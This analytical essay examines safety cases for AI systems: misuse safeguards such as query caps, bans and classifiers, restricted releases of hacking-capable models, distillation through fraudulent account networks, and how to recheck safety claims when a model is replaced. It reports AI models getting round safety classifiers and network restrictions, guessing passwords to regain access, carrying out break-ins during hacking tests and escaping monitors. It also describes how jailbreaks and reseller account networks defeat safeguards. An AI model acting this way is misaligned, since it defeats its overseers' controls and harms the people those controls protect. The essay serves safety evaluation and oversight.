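In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider an imaginary AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every question. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, doesn't raise expected harm above a set threshold. They accept that people can get past the safeguards, but argue that doing so takes long enough to make most novices give up.

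To measure the delay, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the likely steps of an attack. A red team tries to get useful answers, and the developer records how many each member obtains in a given time. An "uplift model" then converts these times into risk. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long attackers are prepared to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t days succeeds. The uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R with no assistant at all.

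The red team's results enter through p. Suppose an attacker with an unguarded assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The attacker makes the same progress E(r) days later, and many attackers would have stopped by then. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, several of which are expert guesses.

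Bans complicate the testing, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main evaluation, red-teamers therefore keep their accounts and take a time penalty whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. That team can't legally try everything a criminal would, so experts adjust its figure.

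Identity checks, bans and the developer's power to withdraw the assistant are infrastructure safeguards. Refusal training and the classifiers that screen inputs and outputs are learned safeguards, as is the daily "patching" that retrains both on newly discovered jailbreaks (tricks that make a model answer what it should refuse).

Account bans depend on the classifiers. The developer closes an account after repeated suspicious requests and relies mostly on a classifier to identify them, so an attacker who never sets off a warning would keep the account indefinitely.

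Under the safety case, the developer has one month to respond when its evaluations show risk heading for the threshold, either by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access. In an example simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after someone releases a jailbreak that works on every question, so a month is fast enough, though the three months depend on the simulation's settings. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or that unfold quickly. The argument also depends on the weights staying secure.

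### How a query cap and bans slow an attacker

Clymer and colleagues don't include a cap on requests, but their approach can accommodate one. Suppose someone needs 300 answers to carry out an attack, and nothing else takes any time. The rest of the set-up is as follows:

- Each account may send 50 requests a day.
- Filters stop nine harmful requests in ten, so an account yields five useful answers a day.
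- The developer closes an account after 100 harmful requests, which takes two days at full speed.
- Getting a new account past the identity checks takes three days.
- The share of attackers willing to continue for at least t days is e^(−t/60), which means an average of 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist |
|---|---|---|
| Cap without bans, one account | 63 | 35% |
| Cap and bans, one account at a time | 150 | 8% |
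| Cap and bans, ten accounts at a time from a reseller | 6 | 90% |
| Cap and bans, one account, a jailbreak that sets off no warnings | 9 | 86% |

Bans cut the number of successful attackers by about three-quarters, as long as each attacker has to obtain accounts personally. In the second row, the attacker uses 30 accounts and spends 90 of the 150 days on identity checks. Buying from a reseller with accounts in stock removes that delay, and using ten accounts together multiplies the cap by ten. The attacker still loses 30 accounts, but at $50 each they would cost $1,500, well within the novice's budget.

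In the last row, the filters and bans have no effect, but the cap still forces the attacker to collect the 300 answers over six days instead of all at once.

Extra accounts help an attacker less if they can't use the answers as fast as they get them. In Clymer and colleagues' example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. At that pace, using 300 answers takes at least 100 days, however many accounts the attacker buys. Assuming such a limit may be reasonable for slow laboratory work, but much less so for writing software.

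### Restricted release of Mythos and Astra

Delay helps less against hacking than against any other kind of harm. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore limited who could use their models' strongest hacking abilities.

| Release | Who gets the strongest hacking abilities | What other customers get |
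|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | No access |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Approved partners, under the name Mythos 5 | The same model, named Fable 5, with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | A small group of testers, then users of a programme for defenders | Astra with stricter refusals, classifiers and monitoring |

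Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, its effort to give defenders of critical software a head start. This restriction supports the configuration claim that only approved organisations can use the model, which an auditor can test by trying to reach it from an unapproved account. To conclude that attackers can't use it, a safety case also needs the sufficiency claim that the approved organisations are honest and can protect their own access.

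The safety case changed with Fable 5, although Anthropic kept an approved list for Mythos 5. An access rule now determines which accounts run without the cyber classifiers. For all other accounts, the safety case depends on the claim that the classifiers, which are learned safeguards, recognise dangerous requests. Anthropic supported this claim with a bug bounty in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

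Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Astra's public version also relies on learned safeguards. OpenAI classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying, so these rates are better for comparing the models than for showing that either could be released safely without other safeguards.

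Neither company has explained its vetting in much detail. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that new partners must meet its security requirements, but doesn't list them. Anthropic chose organisations whose software matters to many people, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Axios reported in June that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk, but hasn't explained how it identifies them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a criminal with a plausible company could qualify for access.

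The June order covered foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model in an emergency, as Clymer and colleagues' case requires. But a safety case shouldn't claim that an access rule excludes a group unless the developer can tell who belongs to that group.

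### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The claim that only approved organisations could use Mythos Preview was false from the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that a handful of people in a private online chat reached it that day. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. This is probably the same incident as the contractors' two weeks of access described earlier.

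SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group reportedly didn't use the model for hacking, and Anthropic found no sign that its core systems were affected. The approved list did little to keep the group out, because they got in through a contractor's environment. Anthropic could have found the gap by checking what contractors' accounts could reach.

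Closing that gap wouldn't remove the risk from approved users. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. If each of 3,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organisations with access in June, and expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. A restricted release will therefore become less effective at keeping outsiders out as it reaches more defenders.

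### Copying a model through fraudulent accounts

A company can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting millions of its answers and training another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Anthropic bans competitors from distilling Claude and doesn't sell access in China. It has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of using fake accounts to get around both rules.

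Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic later told US senators about a separate, larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba. That campaign used nearly 25,000 accounts to make nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

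These counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check them. TechInformed reported that the three companies accused in February had not yet responded publicly.

If the counts are right, a cap on each account achieves little. The February campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account and the Alibaba campaign about 1,150. Spread evenly over three months, 1,150 exchanges is about 13 a day, which is normal for an ordinary customer. A cap low enough to stop the Alibaba campaign would also have stopped many legitimate users, so the developer has to detect groups of coordinated accounts.

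Bans did little better at first. The copiers bought access from resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that by October, Anthropic believed such networks controlled hundreds of thousands of accounts, using false identities and stolen payment methods. A red team testing the identity checks can't use these illegal methods. The networks are also close to the case in the third row of the table, where a supply of ready accounts removes most of the delay.

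Resellers weaken identity checks in another way, because the person who passes the check may not be the person asking the questions. Anthropic described a case in which someone secretly forwarded to Claude requests that were meant for Moonshot's own models. One request came from a user Anthropic believed was affiliated with the Chinese military.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had reduced the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. This figure covers only Claude's written reasoning, from which copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer tokens, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Copiers value this text most, but they can also train on ordinary answers. The figure also leaves out any extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

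A classifier accounts for much of the reduction, so a safety case that cites the reduction depends on a learned safeguard. Anthropic also added some fixed rules. New accounts can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation with Claude, and users who persist with blocked requests face tighter limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where its filters rarely make mistakes, which makes repeated probing more expensive. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours. But it expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

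Copiers can also move to a less protected model. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy hacking skills from Fable 5 while building its GLM-5.3 model, then switched to an older Claude model and one from another American company when Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Restrictions on a developer's newest model therefore protect an ability from copying only if its older models and its competitors' models lack that ability or have similar restrictions.

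### Caps and vetting after a change of model

Under the replacement test, the evidence about identity checks remains valid when the model changes. Clymer and colleagues write that a developer needs only one measurement of the time lost to bans for a given set of checks. That measurement would go out of date if resellers became cheaper or faster. But the developer must repeat the main evaluation for each new model, because the model and its classifiers may be easier or harder to trick.

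A cap that is still enforced can become inadequate as models improve. Suppose a new model's answers are ten times as useful to the attacker in the example, who now needs only 30 answers. Three accounts are enough, the job takes 15 days instead of 150, and 78% of attackers persist instead of 8%. To restore the old delay, the developer would have to cut the cap from 50 requests a day to about two, which few paying customers would accept. Counting requests is also less useful when an agent can work for hours on a single request. A cap on computing time or on the number of systems the agent may contact would correspond more closely to the harm.

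The one-month response deadline may also become too long. It was adequate in the simulation because attackers needed months. If a stronger model lets them finish in two weeks, a developer could meet the deadline and still act too late.

Developers can too easily carry over decisions about trusted users from one model to the next. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it let everyone who already had Mythos Preview upgrade. The earlier vetting probably still sufficed, because Anthropic expected the new model to be comparable in most cases and somewhat stronger in some. After a larger improvement, a partner whose security was good enough for the old model might not be able to protect access to the new one. The developer would then need to reconsider what it required of partners, even if its vetting records were still accurate.

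### The effect of open-weight models

Restricting access to one company's model, like protecting it against theft, matters less once anyone can download a similar one. Developers of open-weight models can't ban users, monitor requests or withdraw the model once they have published the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that the best of these models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

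The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because the test used fewer networks, which had no active defenders. Safeguards barely affected the tests. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but it complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

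Adding four to seven months to the April release of Mythos Preview puts an open-weight equivalent between August and November 2026. This may be too early. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's large jump. The Decoder reports that AISI and a US government centre later jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but still far behind the leading American models. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

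A restricted release protects only temporarily, so its safety case should have an expiry date or a test for when that protection has ended. OpenAI's governance framework already requires a record of the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for releasing a model may no longer hold. That record should include the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model.

The uplift model subtracts the risk that would exist without the developer's assistant, and open-weight models raise that risk. The calculated uplift can therefore fall to zero while the total danger rises, which would make it easier for the developer to justify dropping its restrictions just as attacks became more common. The calculation is sensible for judging whether one company's product makes matters worse, but zero uplift is not evidence that the world is safe.

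Copying other models' abilities through fake accounts can speed up this process. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, and Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. If Anthropic's allegation against Zhipu is true, Zhipu got part of that ability from American models through their public interfaces.

### Costs to customers and defenders

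Wide safety margins block a lot of harmless work. At launch, Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said Fable's classifiers stepped in during under 5% of sessions, but a biologist would have met them far more often. The classifier added after the June order flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The suspension left every Fable user without access for nearly three weeks. Business customers also have to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks spread across many requests.

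OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

Anthropic says its defences against copying have a false positive rate of under 0.1%. At that rate, a service with ten million legitimate requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей* (2026) reports that a doctoral student in Hong Kong, who was using Claude to manage the training of another model, complained that Anthropic had moved him to an older version and cut off his sessions. Anthropic had not commented and the cause is unconfirmed, but this kind of research resembles the activity that the defences look for.

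Restricted release most disadvantages defenders who are not on the approved list. In their first weeks, Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mozilla alone fixed 271 in Firefox. By June, Anthropic had offered that help to about 200 of the hundreds of thousands of organisations it thinks will need it. Others could use its public flaw-finding tool, which ran on weaker models. These defenders get a shorter head start over attackers, or none if they first get a model of this strength when everyone else does.

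## What must be checked again when a new model replaces the old one

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and released its successor, Opus 5.5, 60 days later. A company using Opus 5 as a coding agent could switch to Opus 5.5 by changing a model name in its settings. Its firewall, access lists and approval rules would keep working, but much of the evidence in its safety case would be about a model it no longer used.

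Anthropic faces the same problem at every release, and its publications show roughly how it responds. Its Risk Reports give an overall argument about catastrophic risk that covers all its models. Each new model comes with a system card that explains, among other things, how the model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report.

### Two system cards, 60 days apart

Much of the argument in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies on comparison with other models. The company had already rated the risk from misalignment in a stronger model, Fable 5, as very low. It judged Opus 5 no more capable overall and no worse aligned, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers the same risks and compares the model mainly with Mythos 5.1.

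The table sorts the main claims. Findings about what a model can do count as sufficiency claims here, because they determine how strong the safeguards need to be. The claim that Anthropic has switched on classifiers with a certain policy is a configuration claim, even though classifiers are learned safeguards.

| Claim | Kind | Opus 5, July | Opus 5.5, September | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers apply the stated cyber policy | Configuration | Fable 5's policy, but users may look for flaws in source code | Same policy as Opus 5 | Repeated |
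| Biology safeguards are in place | Configuration | Same level as Opus 4.8 | Expanded set from Fable 5 and 5.1 | Changed |
| Cyber safeguards are strong enough for the model | Sufficiency | Model weaker than Mythos 5 at building attacks | Model at least as strong as Mythos 5.1 | Tested again, on a different premise |
| Model can't replace the rare experts needed for new weapons | Sufficiency | Weaker than Mythos 5 | Close to Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Tested again |
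| Model can't automate AI research | Sufficiency | Comparable to Mythos 5 | At or slightly above Mythos 5.1 | Tested again |
| Model does well in Anthropic's automated alignment audit | Behaviour | Best result so far | Best result so far | Tested again |
| Risk from misalignment is small | Behaviour and sufficiency | Very low | Low | Changed |

Anthropic kept the same cyber policy when Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5, although the new model was stronger. In July, Anthropic could point out that Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to attack a flawed version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos 5 built 132 attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and Opus 5 built 99. By September, Anthropic could no longer make this argument, because Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic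 reported. The safety case then had to rely more on the classifiers. Anthropic tested them again, found no critical jailbreak, and temporarily widened their safety margin.

An earlier upgrade shows how abruptly a sufficiency claim can fail. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 built only two full attacks, while Opus 5 built 99, even though Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on hacking. The test gives the model a known flaw, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds new ones. Still, a customer who had judged a sandbox sufficient against Opus 4.8 would have had little reason to trust that judgement after the upgrade.

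There was less evidence for the claim about weapons experts. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, because it didn't think Opus 5 was more capable than Mythos 5. It based its view that Opus 5 was weaker partly on a small experiment in which each model planned a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. One run of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs, and another delivered none and produced no output for its last eight hours.

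There were three runs in all, two of them with an early version of Opus 5. The model failed because it got stuck checking its own work, which better instructions or a little more training might fix. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biology protections as Opus 4.8, which led thezvi to ask in *Claude Opus 5* why Fable needed stricter classifiers if Opus 5 did not. Two months later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the stricter set.

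Behaviour claims also need to be compared one at a time. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside its limits. But in agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A customer who wrote "the new model is better behaved" into a safety case would be wrong about these refusals. Anthropic had also widened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. When the tests change along with the model, the old model has to be run on the new tests too. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the score changed because of the model or the tests.

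### Claims with little visible support

Readers of the Opus 5 system card can't trace every claim to its evidence. Anthropic lists weight security and access controls among the protections that make the model's risk from known weapons "low but still not negligible", but the card has no section on weight security and refers readers to the latest Risk Report for the reasons. The card says that the controls apply to the new model, but readers can't judge from it whether they are enough.

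The claim that Opus 5 can't automate AI research is also hard to check, and thezvi complained that Anthropic was "going on vibes". Anthropic relied most on the experience of staff who used the model, which did not seem close to replacing them. It also relied on internal measures showing that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of its research speed, but it publishes little about these for competitive reasons. Automated research tasks used to provide further evidence, but Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so Anthropic no longer counts the results as a sign that the model can't automate AI research.

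Anthropic ran these research tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 that it judged representative of the final model. That may well be true, but the argument relies on similarity, just as it would if the results came from a previous model. In November, thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* described a harder case. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. The estimate was for an internal system called Model 4, but METR had tested an early version of Model 3. Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3 that was weaker at AI research than the version METR had tested. Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed its threshold, and thezvi objected that it could not be confident of this. He has a point, since the estimate is so close to a doubling that even a small difference between versions could change the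 conclusion.

Outside testers filled only part of the gap for Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten working days and mainly asked whether it would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

### Why the misalignment rating changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had reported the move from "very low" to "low" three weeks before Opus 5.5, so the new model did not cause it. The card attributed the change to the disclosure of incidents, presumably the break-ins during hacking tests. Anthropic had published the "very low" rating for Opus 5 less than a week before it disclosed those break-ins. One of them dated from January, so Anthropic's records already contained some of the evidence against the rating, but the replacement test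 would not have prompted anyone to look there.

Anthropic based its rating of Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, the model that had carried out one of the break-ins. Anthropic therefore had reason to doubt its rating of Fable 5 and every rating derived from it, even for models that had not misbehaved. A developer that argues by comparison should keep a list of the claims that depend on each reference model, so that it can recheck them all if it finds a problem with that model.

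The break-ins also weakened one step in the July argument. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic had seen the model occasionally try to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions. An early version that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider such actions a significant risk because the model was only trying to finish a task for a user, but the models in the break-ins were also trying to finish tasks. Anthropic put the rate of such attempts at under 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to 1,000 in ten million.

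The wording of the claim changed as well as the rating. In July, Anthropic rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable. Its September summary referred to "catastrophic harm from misalignment", which sounds like a narrower category. If Anthropic intended the difference, the assessment worsened by more than the change in rating suggests, since a narrower category of harm ought to be less likely. The new wording may just be looser, but a safety case should keep the wording of a claim fixed so that readers can compare its ratings over time.

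Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Several are about behaviour, such as the claim that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that affects it in all contexts. Others are about whether mitigations are sufficient. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from misalignment it knows about is "likely to be mitigated", but that harm from the unknown, pervasive kind is only "somewhat likely" to be. An appendix on monitoring lists weight security, sandboxing and code review under the heading "Blocking interventions".

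The behaviour claims rest partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models and on the training processes that produced the current ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also started from experience with earlier models and training incentives. This support is reasonable while the training method stays much the same. A new method weakens it, even if the new model passes every test the old one passed.

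METR reviewed this part of the August report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers can find gaps in the reasoning from the report alone, but they would need access to a sandbox to check whether it works as described.

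### What the rules let a developer carry over

No developer repeats every test for every model, and the rules don't require it. Anthropic allows itself to skip its most demanding investigations for a model that does not advance the frontier, because they would probably not change the assessment. It has to compare the models' capabilities first, and this less demanding test must be good enough to detect a dangerous improvement, because its result determines whether the other investigations take place.

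OpenAI set out more specific conditions in the Frontier Governance Framework it published in May 2026. For models that fall under the EU AI Act, the company must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that "the basis for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable has been materially undermined". Systemic risks are risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths from one incident. OpenAI gives three examples of what might undermine that basis:

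- "the model's capabilities materially change through further post-training"
- "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk"
- "a serious incident"

Claims may also need to be checked again when the model has not been replaced. Further training can reopen sufficiency and behaviour claims, and a new integration can make a configuration claim false. An incident can undermine any kind of claim, even if the model has not changed for months.

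OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if any one of these conditions holds:

- "the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update"
- "we plan to release a more capable model in less than a month"
- "the model is considered similarly safe or safer"

The exemption for unchanged capabilities makes sense for the model itself but does not account for changes around it, such as more skilled attackers or a new open-weight model that is equally capable. The general duty to update would still apply in such cases, but only if somebody noticed the change. Frequent releases make the one-month exemption easy to meet. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Customers often keep using an old model long after its successor arrives, and a report on the successor does not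 update the old model's report.

For the last condition, OpenAI cites Appendix 2.2 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. "Similarly safe or safer" implies a comparison with another model, and if that model is always the previous one, small declines in safety can add up. Suppose a new model counts as similar if attackers get past its safeguards up to 10% more often than they got past its predecessor's. After seven replacements, each at the limit, attackers would succeed almost twice as often as at the start, even though every model had passed its comparison. Comparing each new model with one fully tested reference model prevents this, but every result then depends on that model, as Opus 5's rating depended on Fable 5's.

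The comparison also has to cover each risk separately. Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, but in two tests of whether a model can do harmful side tasks unnoticed, it escaped detection more often than some recent models, though less often than Mythos Preview. A developer who compared only overall capability could miss a change that matters greatly for monitoring.

OpenAI says in its framework that it may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the update requires more safeguards or a new report. This is a sensible first step for any replacement. But these evaluations are optional under the framework, so a safety case could not assume that one had taken place.

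### Tying claims to measurements

Customers have less control than developers because a supplier can update a model without asking them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that this undermines the usual assumption that nobody will alter a system after its assessment. The paper includes a "continuous evolution" pattern, a reusable piece of argument for managing updates and redeployment that combines deduction with inductive comparison.

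For a coding agent, the deductive part could be that no model version reaches the staff until it has passed a list of tests, and that the system restores the previous version if a later test fails. An engineer can check both by submitting a version that is bound to fail. Restoring the previous version does not undo harm the new one has already done. The inductive part would be the results of the old and new versions on the same tasks. The update mechanism is infrastructure and can stay in use for years, but the comparison is out of date as soon as another version arrives.

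In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases" for systems that change too often for occasional rewrites to keep up. These tie the claims in a safety case to measured indicators, with triggers that prompt a review. *A Structured Approach* builds on this work by linking claims to live measurements and proposes software to support the process. One tool would update the safety case after each round of design or testing, another would let government bodies or accredited reviewers check it, and a registry would store the approved versions so that auditors could trace what had changed.

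Suppose a safety case claims that a monitor catches at least 90% of attempts by an agent to leave its sandbox. The company could maintain the claim as follows:

1. Each week, it inserts 100 fake attempts into the agent's records and counts how many the monitor catches.
2. If the monitor catches 85 or fewer, the safety case marks the claim as unsupported.
3. The agent loses its network access until somebody has investigated.

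If the monitor really does catch 90%, a trigger set at 85 or lower will still cause nearly four false alarms a year, because the monitor will score that low by chance in about 7% of weeks. If its true rate has fallen to 80%, the trigger will detect this in the first week about 92% of the time. A higher trigger would miss fewer declines but interrupt work more often, and staff who tire of false alarms may start to ignore them.

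Indicators work well for configuration claims, because software can easily try a forbidden connection every hour. They are much worse at detecting rare events, such as the failures in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's simulations. A new model should therefore trigger new tests even if every indicator looks normal. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what result would matter. Mythos 5.2's biology scores went up without reaching Anthropic's next threshold, and thezvi complained that he could not tell how high a score would have reached it.

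### Replacing the model in a coding agent

Suppose an AI developer uses one of its own models as an agent that fixes bugs in its software. The agent works in a sandbox for up to an hour at a time, and a person must approve each change before it enters the main code. The developer wants to replace the model with one that scores much higher on hacking tests, writes code three times as fast and has weights half the size. The new model was also trained with a new method in which groups of agents practise long tasks together. For now, the tools, permissions and servers stay the same.

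| Safeguard | Claim | Evidence that stands | Evidence to renew | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | The agent can read three code repositories and no passwords | Permission list, log of refused requests | Attempts by the new model to gain more access | Higher hacking score |
| Weight security | Copying the weights unnoticed would take over a year | Approval records, tests of the egress limit | Time needed to copy the smaller file, location of every copy | New weights file |
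| Sandbox | The agent can't reach the internet | Gateway rules, log of failed connections | Escape attempts by the new model in a copy of the sandbox | Hacking score above the margin in the old tests |
| Rate limits | The agent can't do more damage in an hour than staff can undo in a day | Tests of the limit of 200 commands an hour | Worst damage the new model could do with 200 commands | Any large gain in capability |
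| Human approval | A person checks every change and catches 90% of planted faults | Tests in which the system rejects unapproved changes | Catch rate for faults written by the new model, workload per reviewer | Faster or more complex code |
| Deployment scope | The agent works only on internal tools, through which it could not do serious harm | Account list, repository settings | Assessment of what the new model could do through those tools | New abilities |

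Some checks are quick to repeat. If the egress limit meant that copying the old weights would take 400 days, copying a file half the size takes 200, so the claim of "over a year" is now false even though the limit still works. An engineer can find this out in a minute and lower the limit. Measuring how many planted faults the reviewers catch takes longer, because the new model has to write the faults and the reviewers must not know which changes contain them.

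The sandbox needs the most rechecking. Suppose the old model made 3,000 attempts to escape, each lasting an hour, and never succeeded. By the same arithmetic as for the software tests at Sizewell B, the developer could be 95% confident that the old model's chance of escaping was below one in 1,000 per attempt. That figure applies only to the old model, so the developer has to repeat the attempts with the new one, unless the old tests left a margin wide enough to cover its higher hacking score.

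The table leaves out behaviour claims, such as "the agent does not hide faults in its code". The old test results for these claims no longer count, and the new training method makes them harder to replace. With the old method, the good behaviour of a series of earlier models gave the developer some added confidence. A model that learned in groups may have habits that none of those models had, and tests designed around the earlier models' faults may not reveal those habits. The research model behind most of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face had also learned to work with other agents. For this replacement, the developer should add tests in which several copies of the model can communicate.

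The developer also has to measure the error rates of its learned safeguards again, including activation monitors and any classifier that judges commands.

The order of the work matters because some results make later tests unnecessary:

1. Engineers check the configuration without running any model.
2. The developer measures the new model's capabilities and compares them with the margins in the old tests.
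3. The new model attacks an isolated copy of the sandbox and the access controls.
4. Testers examine its behaviour, using new scenarios as well as old ones.
5. A few teams use it, with the old model ready to take over again.

If the new model escapes in the third step, the developer can stop without running the remaining steps. The configuration checks come first because a test in a misconfigured environment is of little use and can do harm, as Irregular's customers discovered. The developer must also assume the model is not holding back in the second step. If the developer has reason to doubt this, it should run the third step whatever the model scored in the second.

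### Changes that arrive with a new model

The example kept everything else the same, but suppliers rarely do. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes several changes that came with Opus 5.5. Users can no longer turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and released an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect. Even if the new sandbox is better in every respect, a company that adopts it can't rely on its evidence about the old one, so it has to check the new rules and run the escape tests again.

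Two customers with the same model can have different safeguards. With Opus 5.5, the block on editing earlier parts of a conversation applies only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. A company that tests a new account and then runs its agent through an old one would be relying on a safeguard that the old account lacks. Anthropic also passes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, so an agent that nominally runs on Opus 5.5 may do part of its work with an older model, and the safety case has to cover both models.

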